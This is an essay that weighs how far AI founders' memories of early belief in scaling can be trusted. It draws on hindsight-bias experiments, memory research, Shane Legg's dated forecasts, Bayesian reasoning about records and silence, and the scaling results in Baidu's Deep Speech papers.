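The founding experiments come from Israel in the early 1970s. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes giving students about 150 words on an episode they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group saw only the description, while each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as fact, which was false for three of the four. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons like this, students who were told an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

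Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students rated the relevance of each part of the description on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.8 among students who thought the British had won, 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had, and 4.3 among those who knew neither. Similarly, to a founder looking back on years of experiments, the run in which a larger speech model did better now looks important, and he may have forgotten runs in which extra size made no difference.

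Fischhoff then gave 80 students the same materials and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. The average shift was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before. When he asked another 94 students to guess the answers of people who didn't know the outcome, the shift was 8.7 points.

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it looked to others, so hindsight bias alone would make founders remember their colleagues as more open to scaling than they were. Many founders instead describe most of their colleagues as sceptical. Either those colleagues were sceptical, or something else is shaping the memory, such as a wish to stand out.

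All these students were estimating what they or others would have thought. Fischhoff and Beyth, in *I Knew It Would Happen* (a 1974 report, published as a journal article in 1975), tested people's memory of forecasts they had actually made, which is closer to a founder's situation. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they gave students fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, including a meeting with Mao and an agreement on a joint space programme, and asked for the probability of each. Weeks or months later, without having warned the students, they asked them to fill in the questionnaire again with the same numbers, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

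For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower ones, which is close to chance. Based on lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students who had given an event a 30% chance would typically remember giving it about 65% if they thought it had happened and about 26% if they thought it hadn't. These figures are rough because some of the points used to fit the lines are based on five or fewer answers.

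The bias was also more common after a longer delay. Among students who answered again after two weeks, 67% showed it for events they thought had happened, compared with 84% after three to six months. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Founders are usually recalling beliefs they held five or more years earlier.

Fischhoff and Beyth sorted the answers by what each student believed had happened, because the students often disagreed with one another and with the newspapers. So the bias doesn't seem to require a settled outcome. The claim that scaling is sufficient remains unproven, but a founder who is convinced that human-level AI is close could still come to remember always having expected it.

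### The size of the effect, and whether it replicates

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more probable than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier analysed 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations, which they called small.

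An effect of 0.39 could be too high or too low for founders. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Both findings suggest a smaller effect for founders, because the success of scaling is a real event and a very good outcome for people who own shares in AI companies. But the long delay and the ready-made explanation would tend to increase the effect.

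Expertise may not protect against hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 analysis found less bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Deliberate attempts to reduce the bias have had mixed results. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently, and they cite a study in which this reduced the bias among physicians but didn't eliminate it. Guilbault and colleagues pooled many kinds of attempt and found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects. An interviewer could still usefully ask a founder what result in 2016 would have persuaded him that scaling was failing.

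Recent replications of the 1975 experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an effect of 0.60, well above the average. They also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 experiment on judgements about the future with 608 participants and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online replication atlas. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference when they repeated the same 1975 experiment with 431 people in Brazil. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12.

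FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a second failed replication, by Pinto (2024). It may not be independent of the first, because both also looked at depressive symptoms and reported their main result in nearly the same words. Hindsight bias in its original form is probably real but less dependable than its fame suggests.

None of these replications repeated the Nixon study, in which people recalled their own forecasts. Newer work on that kind of memory suggests that hindsight bias can spread from one subject to related ones. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Julia Groß and colleagues of people who had estimated the values of a set of objects. Learning the true values of other objects of the same kind was enough to produce hindsight bias about the original estimates. If this holds outside the laboratory,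 learning how language models turned out could change what a founder remembers expecting from speech models.

### Executives and would-be founders

Management researchers often have to ask executives about past decisions. Huber and Power (1985) reviewed sources of error in managers' recollections and offered guidelines for reducing them. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past, or Is It?*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, and two years later asked them what those strategies had been two years before. In 58% of cases the recollection disagreed with the earlier report. Golden concluded that the errors appeared to be systematic, and that they might come from faulty memory or from attempts to put past behaviour in a good light.

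These executives were recalling their own companies' strategies after only two years, so the result seems to cast doubt on founders' accounts too. But Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and found the situation "not so dire". They argued that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure is reliable enough. Unreliable questions produce disagreement even when nobody has forgotten anything. If, to invent a figure, 30% of executives would answer a vague question about strategy differently on Friday than on Monday, a good part of Golden's 58% could come from the question.

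Founders' answers to the question "When did you start to believe in scaling?" are very unreliable, because a founder can honestly answer it in at least five ways. Founders would probably answer more reliably if asked how large a model they had trained by the end of 2016, or what they expected from the next one.

Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, found that people who gave up trying to start a business recalled a lower probability of success than they had stated during the attempt. Scribbr's student guide *What Is Hindsight Bias?* reports that, of 705 entrepreneurs whose start-ups failed, 77.3% had expected to succeed, but only 58% said afterwards that they had expected to. The guide describes these figures as shares of entrepreneurs, whereas Cassar and Craig write about the probability of success.

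Cassar and Craig's finding concerns people who failed. By the same logic, founders who succeeded should remember giving themselves better odds than they did, but the finding doesn't show this. Roese and Vohs note that people who controlled a situation that went badly tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Successful founders have no such reason to play down their foresight, and both hindsight bias and the wish to look good would lead them to exaggerate it.

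### Putting a memory in the wrong year

Telescoping is the tendency to remember an event as more recent than it was. The statisticians John Neter and Joseph Waksberg described it in 1964, in *A Study of Response Errors in Expenditures Data from Household Interviews*. When interviewers asked American households about home repairs during a recent period, some included earlier jobs. Neter and Waksberg reduced the error by interviewing people more than once and reminding them of the jobs they had already reported. Later researchers found that people also make the opposite mistake, most often with recent events. People tend to remember events more than a few years old as more recent than they were.

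Most founders are describing events more than a few years old, so telescoping should make them date their belief in scaling too late, which would make them look less far-sighted than they were. Telescoping can't explain dates that are too early, such as Amodei's for GPT-1. Those errors could come from hindsight bias, a bad inference from some other date, or a wish to have been first.

People rarely remember a date directly. They usually work it out from landmarks, such as the job they had or who else was there, and a landmark that covers a shorter period gives a more precise date. Amodei spent only a short time at Baidu, so if he remembers an experiment with his colleagues there, the date can't be far wrong. He later spent several years at OpenAI, and his date for a memory from the middle of that period could easily be off by a year.

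Beliefs are harder to date than events because they can form gradually. A founder may take three years to conclude that scaling works across many kinds of data, without noticing when he became convinced. If an interviewer asks for a date, he has to choose one episode to represent the whole process. He may remember that episode and its date correctly and still give a misleading answer about when he came to believe in scaling.

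### Retelling, and the Watergate tapes

Founders have also told these stories many times, to investors, recruits and journalists. Telling a story for a purpose can change how the teller remembers it. In *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories* (2000), Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh had students read a story about roommates who did both likeable and annoying things. Some students then wrote a letter recommending one of the roommates, and others wrote a complaint. When they later tried to recall the original story, their memories were biased towards the letter they had written. A founder who has often presented early experiments as the start of a successful company may have trouble remembering them as anything else.

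Researchers can rarely compare someone's memory of a conversation with a recording of it. The psychologist Ulric Neisser did so in *John Dean's Memory* (1981). Dean, President Nixon's former White House counsel, testified to a Senate committee in June 1973 about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. He described dozens of conversations in such detail that some reporters called him a human tape recorder. The committee then learned that Nixon had been recording his meetings, and transcripts eventually became public.

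Neisser examined a meeting on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted the burglars. Dean testified that Nixon had told him he was pleased the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the men indicted. He also testified that he had warned Nixon the matter might unravel some day. Neisser found neither remark in the transcript. Dean had instead assured Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise".

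The tapes nevertheless confirmed Dean's main claim, that Nixon knew about the cover-up and took part in it. Neisser argued that Dean had remembered the gist of many conversations and built single scenes from it, placing himself nearer the centre than he had been. Dean remembered a meeting on 21 March 1973 more accurately, at which he gave Nixon a report he had prepared in advance. But he testified that Nixon had discussed finding a million dollars for the burglars on 13 March, when the tapes show that this discussion was part of the 21 March meeting.

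Dean's false memory of warning the president closely resembles a founder's claim of foresight. By the time he testified, the cover-up had collapsed, and he remembered having said that it might. He was under oath and recalling a conversation from nine months earlier. Founders are describing less memorable conversations, usually after several years. If their memories work like his, they are likely to be right that they ran experiments on speech and that larger models did better, but less likely to be right about who said what, how sure they were, and how far the idea was their own.

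### What a group average says about one person

This evidence can't show that any particular founder's account is false, because Dean was one witness and the other studies describe groups. About a quarter of Fischhoff and Beyth's students did not show the bias, even for events they believed had happened, and 42% of Golden's executives had recollections that agreed with their earlier reports.

Founders also differ from the people in these experiments. Nixon's travels were a classroom exercise for most of the students, whereas founders' belief in scaling may have decided where they worked and what they worked on. They could remember it better for that reason, but they have also told the story more often and have more to gain from it, which could distort their memory. I know of no experiment that shows which effect is stronger.

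A biased memory can still reflect a real belief. Someone who gave scaling a 70% chance of success in 2016 and now remembers giving it 90% has exaggerated his confidence, but he was still an early believer.

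## What a dated record can and cannot prove

In an autobiography he wrote for his family in 1876, Charles Darwin recalled how he had discovered natural selection 38 years earlier. He said that in October 1838, fifteen months after he began his enquiry into species, he happened to read Thomas Malthus's essay on population for amusement, and it gave him the theory he needed. Historians can check this account against his surviving notebooks.

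Darwin was right about reading Malthus and nearly right about when, since he made his notes on 28 September. He was less accurate about how he had been thinking. In his autobiography he claimed to have collected facts "without any theory", but he filled the notebook he opened in July 1837 with theories, and drew a branching tree of species in it under the words "I think". Victorian readers admired patient collecting, and Darwin may have remembered himself as more patient than he was. People admire founders for early conviction, so founders might remember being convinced earlier than they were.

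### What makes a record strong

A record is good evidence of a past belief if we know who wrote it and when, if it is specific, if someone without the belief would probably not have written it, and if the writer stood to lose something by being wrong. Few records meet all these conditions.

To show when someone came to believe something, a record has to date from around that time, and signing a later account doesn't make up for the delay. American Heritage quotes a report on three volumes of sworn statements by veterans of a battle in the American Revolution. Some of the men could not have been near the battle. They had told the story so often that they no longer separated what they had seen from what they had read or heard, and a committee judged much of the material worthless. A record's date is also harder to dispute when someone else holds a copy. When Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin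 his own version of natural selection in 1858, Darwin's friends could show that Darwin had the theory first, partly because he had set it out in a letter to the botanist Asa Gray the year before.

The views in an AI paper are harder to attribute to one person than those in a Victorian letter. A paper with twenty authors shows what all of them were willing to sign, but some may have believed more than it claims and others less.

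The wording of a record matters because a sceptic would be just as likely as a believer to write some sentences. In 2015 almost anyone in the field could have written "we plan to train a bigger network", but few people would have forecast how much a tenfold increase in size would cut the error unless they held the regularity claim. Even that forecast would not be evidence of whether its author held the sufficiency claim.

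People have the most to lose from a wrong prediction when they bet money on it. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* describes a public registry of long-term bets that opened in 2002. The investor Warren Buffett used it to bet Ted Seides of Protégé Partners about a million dollars that a stock market index would outperform hedge funds. Seides conceded in May 2017. We know from the bet what each man believed in 2008, so we don't need to rely on his later account.

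Some organisations create strong records on purpose. Bell Labs had its researchers record ideas in dated notebooks and colleagues sign the pages, because a patent could depend on who had an idea first. On 29 December 1939 the physicist William Shockley wrote in his notebook that an amplifier made from semiconductors was possible in principle. This is excellent evidence that he believed it eight years before Bell Labs had a working transistor, but he didn't yet know how to make one. His early designs failed, and his colleagues John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor on a different principle.

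The historian Lillian Hoddeson has written about the invention of the transistor and the making of the atomic bomb, using both documents and interviews with the physicists involved. Her paper *The conflict of memories and documents* (2006) is about cases where the two disagree. History Matters, a teaching site for historians, warns against treating interviews as raw data, because an interview is "inevitably an act of memory". Documents can mislead too. A notebook contains only what its owner thought worth noting, and people exaggerate in grant applications and are polite in emails. A memory and a document can also seem to conflict because they are about different claims. A founder might remember believing in scaling in 2014, while an email from 2015 shows him doubting that language models would ever be useful. Both could be accurate if he held the task claim for speech and rejected the breadth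 claim.

A record that researchers can read is also much better evidence than one somebody has only mentioned. Amodei's description of his "Big Blob of Compute" document is a recollection, so, like his other recollections, it could be wrong about when he wrote the document and what it claimed.

### Shane Legg's forecasts

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, left a record that does well on most of these tests. His December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) reviewed his predictions and forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would reach roughly human level. He thought 2025 was the most likely year. The probability-weighted average of his possible dates was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance to 2018–2036.

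The date of Legg's forecast is secure. A reader forwarded the whole text to a mailing list within a day, and *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported the same figures that month. If Legg had later changed the forecast to look more accurate, it would no longer have matched these records.

The forecast also carried some risk for Legg, who was then a young academic. In a comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". Another commenter, Carl Shulman, objected that Legg needed a good explanation for being 90% sure of a window that most people with similar knowledge would not have chosen.

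Legg's predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. He predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine that year reached a little under half of that on the benchmark he was using, and none passed 10^18 until 2022. At the end of 2011 he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a network that could caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022.

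All this is strong evidence that Legg expected human-level AI early, but not that he held the sufficiency claim. In 2009 he thought computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms". He expected these to come from several lines of research, including deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, and he looked to neuroscience for design hints. By the definitions used here, his forecast relied on computing power plus inventions that nobody had yet made.

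Legg's later account is mostly consistent with the record. In October 2023 he told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed his beliefs "around 2001", after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Together these would make scalable algorithms so valuable that researchers would probably find them. In the same interview, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

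Legg's account of when he first predicted 2025 has shifted slightly. In a December 2009 blog post, he wrote that 2025 had been his prediction for the last ten years, and a year later he dated it to 1999. The 2009 post proves only what he thought when he wrote it. For anything earlier, it is another recollection, though one made much closer to the time.

His forecast was also less constant than people now suggest. Frontier Voices, an online archive of statements by AI leaders, credits him with sixteen years of consistency and with a 50/50 chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, which it dates to 2009. He didn't use that term or those odds in his 2009 post. The 2028 figure was an average, which a few late dates can pull upwards, so he may have thought AGI by 2028 slightly more likely than not. His uncertainty also grew. In 2009 he left only a 10% chance that AGI would arrive outside the period from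 2018 to 2036. In a 2011 interview he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050, which leaves at least 20% outside the same period. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as unchanged, which was true of the average and the most likely year.

### How far a record should move us

A hypothetical example shows how much stronger evidence a record can be than a recollection. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a founder held the breadth claim by 2015, that 95% of founders who held it by then would say so today, and that 40% of those who didn't would claim they had, because of hindsight bias or because it makes a better story.

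Bayes' rule tells us how to revise the 20%. We express it as odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the founder held the belief divided by its probability if he didn't:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance that the founder held the belief is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. His recollection has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.59, which is a 37% chance, so it is still more likely that he didn't hold the belief, even though he clearly says he did.

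Suppose we find a record that is ten times as likely to exist if the founder held the belief as if he didn't. The odds that he held it rise to about 5.9 to 1, or an 86% chance. If we find nothing, we need to know how often such records exist. Suppose they exist for 50% of founders who held the belief and for 5% of those who didn't, perhaps because some of them exaggerated in a pitch to investors. Finding no record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the chance that he held the belief from 37% to 24%.

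| Invented example | Held the belief | Did not hold it | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All founders | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Say they held it | 190 | 320 | 37% |
| Say so, and a record supports them | 95 | 16 | 86% |
| Say so, but a full search finds no record | 95 | 304 | 24% |

The result depends on how many people who didn't hold the belief would claim they had. If only 10% would, the recollection alone would raise the chance that the founder held the belief to 70%, but if 80% would, the chance would rise only to 23%. Such false claims can be common. John F. Kennedy won just under 50% of the popular vote in 1960, but after his assassination about 65% of people surveyed said they had voted for him. Even if every real Kennedy voter said so, about 30% of the others must have too. If we use 30% instead of 40%, the founder's recollection would raise the chance to 44%.

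A second interview adds very little, because the founder may just be repeating his earlier answer. Its likelihood ratio is close to one, so multiplying the odds by 2.4 again would wrongly give 59%. For the same reason, the calculation for the record works only if the founder's memory isn't based on that record. If he rereads an ambiguous email from 2015 and decides that it shows early belief in scaling, the email and his recollection count as one piece of evidence.

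### When silence is evidence

The last row of the table is an argument from silence, which infers that someone did not hold a belief because the records do not mention it. Historians rightly distrust such arguments, but some are sound. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks outside, that is evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left some. It isn't evidence if nobody has looked, or if a friend staying in the cabin always covers up the tracks.

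Most searches for a founder's early views are incomplete. If a researcher in the invented example would find an existing record only half the time, failing to find one would lower the chance from 37% only to 31%, rather than to 24%. The friend in the cabin also has real counterparts. A company can keep its files closed, and parties to a lawsuit can choose which emails to release.

Even with every document available, silence counts against a belief only if the subject would have come up and the speaker was free to discuss it. If a researcher gave an hour-long talk in 2015 on the obstacles to human-level AI, and listed memory, planning and common sense without mentioning larger networks or more compute, he probably did not hold the sufficiency claim. But if he published a paper on speech recognition errors that year, he would have left out human-level AI whatever he believed, because the reviewers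 and readers wanted to know about speech. And since AGI researchers around 2009 were afraid of looking like cranks, the absence of AGI from their papers is poor evidence of what they expected.

Darwin held a theory for years without publishing it. Between 1838 and 1858 he published books on coral reefs, volcanic islands and barnacles without announcing natural selection in any of them. But in 1844 he wrote a long private essay on it, and told his friend Joseph Hooker that admitting species could change was "like confessing a murder". A historian who had only the published books would wrongly conclude that he had no such theory.

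Private papers can mislead in the same way. Darwin cut pages out of his notebooks to use elsewhere, and the first printed edition, in 1960, lacked many of them. The missing pages, which included his notes on Malthus, were not printed until 1967. Until then, a reader could have wrongly argued from the absence of those notes that Malthus mattered less to Darwin than he later claimed.

Important conversations may leave no written record. Hoyle, in *Oral History*, quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. on statesmen who telephone instead of writing a letter when speed and secrecy matter. Founders who share an office can just talk in person. But it's easy to exaggerate how much goes unrecorded. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, who wrote the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that the folklore about the United States building the atomic bomb without paperwork was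 misleading.

In 2023 Legg named the growth of data as one of the two main points he had taken from Kurzweil, but he didn't mention it in the 2009 post. It was relevant there, since he discussed the growth of computing power at length and gave his reasons for expecting AGI. He was concentrating on what he had learned that year, though, mostly about the brain, and he may have covered data elsewhere. The omission makes it somewhat more likely that data became important in his account only after language models had shown its value, but it doesn't come close to proving that he ignored data in 2009.

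People may also stay silent now when someone asks them for a document. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, argue that silence is revealing when a person knows the answer, would like to give a particular one, and would suffer for lying. In one of their experiments, 325 people read about politicians who ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had made the country richer. Readers tended to conclude that the reforms had failed. They concluded this more strongly when the silent politician was the finance minister, who would know, than when it was a junior politician, who might not. They also concluded it more strongly when the politician was in parliament, where lying was illegal.

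Although the experiment shows how people reason and doesn't measure how often silent politicians have something to hide, the same reasoning applies to founders. A founder who often describes a far-sighted early memo has good reason to publish it. If he never does, even when asked, we should lower our estimate of how far-sighted it was. We shouldn't lower it much if the memo belongs to a former employer or contains trade secrets, because he might then withhold it whatever it said.

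### Who gets interviewed

A founder may remember correctly and have the documents to prove it, but still have been lucky. Journalists and podcasters seek out people whose bets paid off. Gardner (2010) complains in *2010*, an article on that year's failed predictions, that pundits can't lose because reporters cite their successful predictions as proof of wisdom and everybody forgets the failed ones.

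A dated email can confirm that a founder believed in scaling in 2014, but it can't prove that the belief came from special insight. Suppose a hundred young researchers that year each bet their career on an idea about what would produce general AI, chosen more or less at random, and ten of them bet on scaling. Ten years later those ten run companies, and interviewers ask them how they knew. All ten truthfully answer that they believed in scaling in 2014, and their emails confirm it, but they were only lucky. The other ninety were just as sure of something else, and nobody interviews them.

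Legg wasn't alone in his forecast. According to AI Impacts (2018), nearly half of 60 participants surveyed at a 2011 conference on AGI expected AGI before 2030. People who attend such a conference are far from typical of AI researchers, but this means that many people in Legg's part of the field held roughly his view, and few of them went on to found a laboratory like DeepMind. When Shulman asked Legg in 2009 why others disagreed with him, Legg replied that the few people he had asked who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar estimates, but that this was quite likely a selection bias.

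Interviewers can also select from one person's predictions. In 2023 Patel read Legg his forecast from the end of 2011 and asked how Legg had made such an accurate estimate so early. Patel didn't read out Legg's prediction, from the same post, of a proto-AGI within eight years, which hadn't come true on time. He had no obligation to, since he was asking about AGI, but listeners who heard only the forecast that still looked good would overrate Legg's record.

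To tell insight from luck, we would need all of a person's forecasts, including the failures, and some idea of what others concluded from the same evidence. The person's reasons also matter. A researcher who wrote in 2014 that speech models would keep improving because larger networks make better use of data deserves more credit than one who was equally confident because a colleague was.

The Long Bets registry solves part of this problem, because it keeps both Seides's losing side of the bet and Buffett's winning one. But it never really caught on. We mostly have to learn what founders believed about scaling from documents that people wrote for other purposes, such as reporting a result or recruiting a colleague.

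## What Baidu's speech recognition papers of 2014 to 2017 show

Dario Amodei worked at Baidu for less than a year, but we can compare his story about speech recognition with papers the lab published at the time. They mostly support it, in one respect more strongly than his own memory does. He told Fridman that he didn't measure things precisely in those days, but a 2015 paper he co-authored reports that errors fell along a power law as the training data grew.

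### The lab Amodei joined

*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, December 2014) replaced the usual chain of hand-built speech components with a neural network that turns sound directly into letters. The network takes in a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency in each short slice of a recording. For each slice, it outputs a probability for every letter of the alphabet. One of its five hidden layers is recurrent, so the layer's result for one slice feeds into its calculation for the next. This layer runs both forwards and backwards, so the network can use the sounds before and after each slice. A separate model of English word sequences then corrects spellings such as "bostin".

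"Deep Speech: Scaling up end-to-end speech recognition" (2014) describes networks trained on several graphics chips, the largest of them on more than 7,000 hours of speech, 5,000 of which Baidu had collected itself. On a standard set of phone calls, the paper reports a word error rate of 16.0%, when the best published figure was 18.4%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

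One comparison in the paper is good evidence for the value of more data. Deep Speech had an error rate of 25.9% when trained on 300 hours of phone calls and 16.0% when trained on 2,300 hours. A rival system that used a neural network for only one stage improved much less, from 20.5% with 300 hours to 19.9% with about 2,000. Some of Deep Speech's gain had other causes, because the 16.0% came from averaging four slightly larger networks. But Baidu's researchers had good reason to think their approach made better use of extra data than older ones did.

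*Deep Speech: Scaling up end-to-end speech recognition* (2014) expects its approach to keep improving with more computing power and larger datasets, a claim about scaling on one task. It doesn't present this as a new idea, and calls the value of scalability in deep learning "well-studied". Dario Amodei is not among the paper's eleven authors, and its acknowledgments thank him only for "helpful conversations". He had joined Baidu's lab the month before the paper came out, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews.

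When Amodei arrived, his new colleagues were about to publish a paper with "Scaling up" in its title. He told Patel that he hadn't known his approach was unusual, and it wasn't unusual in that lab. The simple experiments he describes, with more layers and more data, probably continued the lab's existing programme. That makes his story more believable but the idea less his own.

### The power law in Deep Speech 2

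A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a much larger system. The training data included 11,940 hours of English speech and 9,400 hours of Mandarin, and the best English network had eleven layers and 100 million parameters. Training one model would have taken three to six weeks on a single graphics chip, but using 8 or 16 chips cut that to three to five days.

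Baidu's researchers measured the effect of data by training a 68-million-parameter network on each of several random samples of the English recordings. The table below gives the networks' error rates on ordinary and noisy speech. The exponents, calculated from those rates, show how steeply the error fell from the row above.

| Hours of speech | Error, ordinary speech | Exponent | Error, noisy speech | Exponent |
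|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | | 50.97% | |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 0.33 | 22.99% | 0.35 |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 0.24 | 20.41% | 0.17 |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 0.22 | 15.90% | 0.27 |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 0.17 | 13.59% | 0.23 |

Amodei and colleagues wrote that the error rate "decreases with a power law", by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. If the error is proportional to H^(−b), where H is the number of hours, we can work out the exponent b from that figure:

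10^(−b) = 0.6, so b = −log10(0.6) ≈ 0.22

Doubling the data then multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, which is a fall of 14%.

The results only partly fit this rule. From 1,200 to 12,000 hours, the error fell by 39% on ordinary speech and 41% on noisy speech, but from 120 to 1,200 hours it fell by 53% and 55%. A power law has a constant exponent, whereas on ordinary speech the exponent drops at every step. A straight line through the first two results on logarithmic axes would have predicted an error of 6.5% at 12,000 hours, but the actual error was 8.5%.

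A power law with a floor fits the results for ordinary speech much better:

error = 5.6 + 23.6 × (H / 120)^(−0.46)

This formula is not in the paper. Its three constants make the curve pass through the results for 120, 1,200 and 12,000 hours, so only the other two results test it. It gives error rates of 11.6% at 2,400 hours and 9.5% at 6,000, almost exactly the measured rates. The same method works less well for noisy speech, where it misses the result at 2,400 hours by 1.4 percentage points. A floor on the error rate is plausible because a network of fixed size can learn only a limited amount, however much data it gets.

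The choice of curve matters for extrapolation. At 120,000 hours, the 40% rule in Deep Speech 2 would give an error of 5.1%, while the curve with a floor would give 6.6%. Deep Speech 2 includes no such forecast and states only that its results imply a speech system will continue to improve with more labelled data.

Deep Speech 2 reported that speech recognition error fell predictably as training data grew. It covered a hundredfold range of data and described the curve as a power law. The paper appeared in December 2015, before anyone had shown much of what large language models could do. That account is considerably more precise than Amodei's recollection that he and his colleagues had an informal sense of the effect.

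Amodei's account of his own work may still be accurate. The paper lists its 34 authors alphabetically, which is why his name comes first, and it has no note on who did what, so someone else may have measured the effect of data. He was also describing late 2014, a year before the paper appeared. Either way, hindsight bias would normally make a founder remember his early evidence as more exact than it was, but Amodei remembers it as less exact, so he probably didn't embellish this part of the story.

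### Bigger networks and deeper ones

The evidence on network size is more limited. With one type of network, the error on ordinary speech fell from 10.6% at 18 million parameters to 9.1% at 38 million, 8.5% at 70 million and 7.8% at 100 million. Doubling the size lowered the error by about 12% on average, but the gains were uneven. Amodei and colleagues fitted no curve to these results and wrote only that performance improved consistently.

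Big Technology describes the team's speech paper as showing that model size "directly correlated with performance", and quotes Amodei recalling "very smooth trends". The paper does show the correlation, but it identifies a power law only for data. It compares four network sizes, the largest less than six times the smallest, which are too few to establish a smooth trend. Amodei may have seen smoother unpublished results.

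He also told Patel that he had added layers to the network and seen it improve. Deep Speech 2 includes an experiment on this, but it wasn't scaling in the strict sense, because the networks compared all had 38 million parameters and the deeper ones had narrower layers. With batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range, going from one recurrent layer to seven cut the error from 14.4% to 9.5% with no extra data. Without it, the error stopped improving after five recurrent layers.

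That is a larger cut than the one from increasing the model's size from 18 million parameters to 100 million. A researcher at Baidu in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that clever design mattered as much as size. The paper's introduction gives equal weight to architecture, data and computation, while Amodei's later accounts of Baidu mostly stress data and computation.

### How far the speech papers go

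Both Deep Speech papers support the task claim. Deep Speech 2 also supports the regularity claim for data, though the curve bends.

"Deep Speech 2" comes closest to claiming that scaling works beyond speech when it says that the same approach had brought great advances in computer vision and natural language. It doesn't suggest that errors in those fields follow a similar curve. Its Mandarin experiments don't test the claim either, because they compare designs of about the same size. This fits Amodei's recollection that he at first thought the effect might be peculiar to speech, although the paper, which he co-wrote, had mentioned the approach's success in other fields by December 2015.

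The claim that scaling is enough to reach human-level AI doesn't appear in these papers. Deep Speech 2's most ambitious goal, which it describes as within reach, is a single speech system that outperforms humans in most situations. Because the papers are about speech, the omission is weak evidence of what the researchers expected from scaling more broadly.

The lab's spending is poor evidence of commitment to scaling. Big Technology reports that Baidu gave Andrew Ng $100 million to research and deploy AI. A search company could justify buying chips and recording thousands of hours of speech even if it expected only better voice products.

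### Four kinds of data in 2017

Other members of the lab tested the breadth claim after Amodei had left for Google and then OpenAI. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, December 2017) reported learning curves for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Amodei is not one of its nine authors, but at least two of them, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, had worked with him on Deep Speech 2.

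For each task, they chose one or more of the best available network designs and divided the training data into samples, each about twice as large as the one before. They trained networks of various sizes on each sample and kept the one that did best on held-out data. They then fitted a power law to the results:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that determines how quickly the error falls. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. The percentages in the table follow from the reported exponents.

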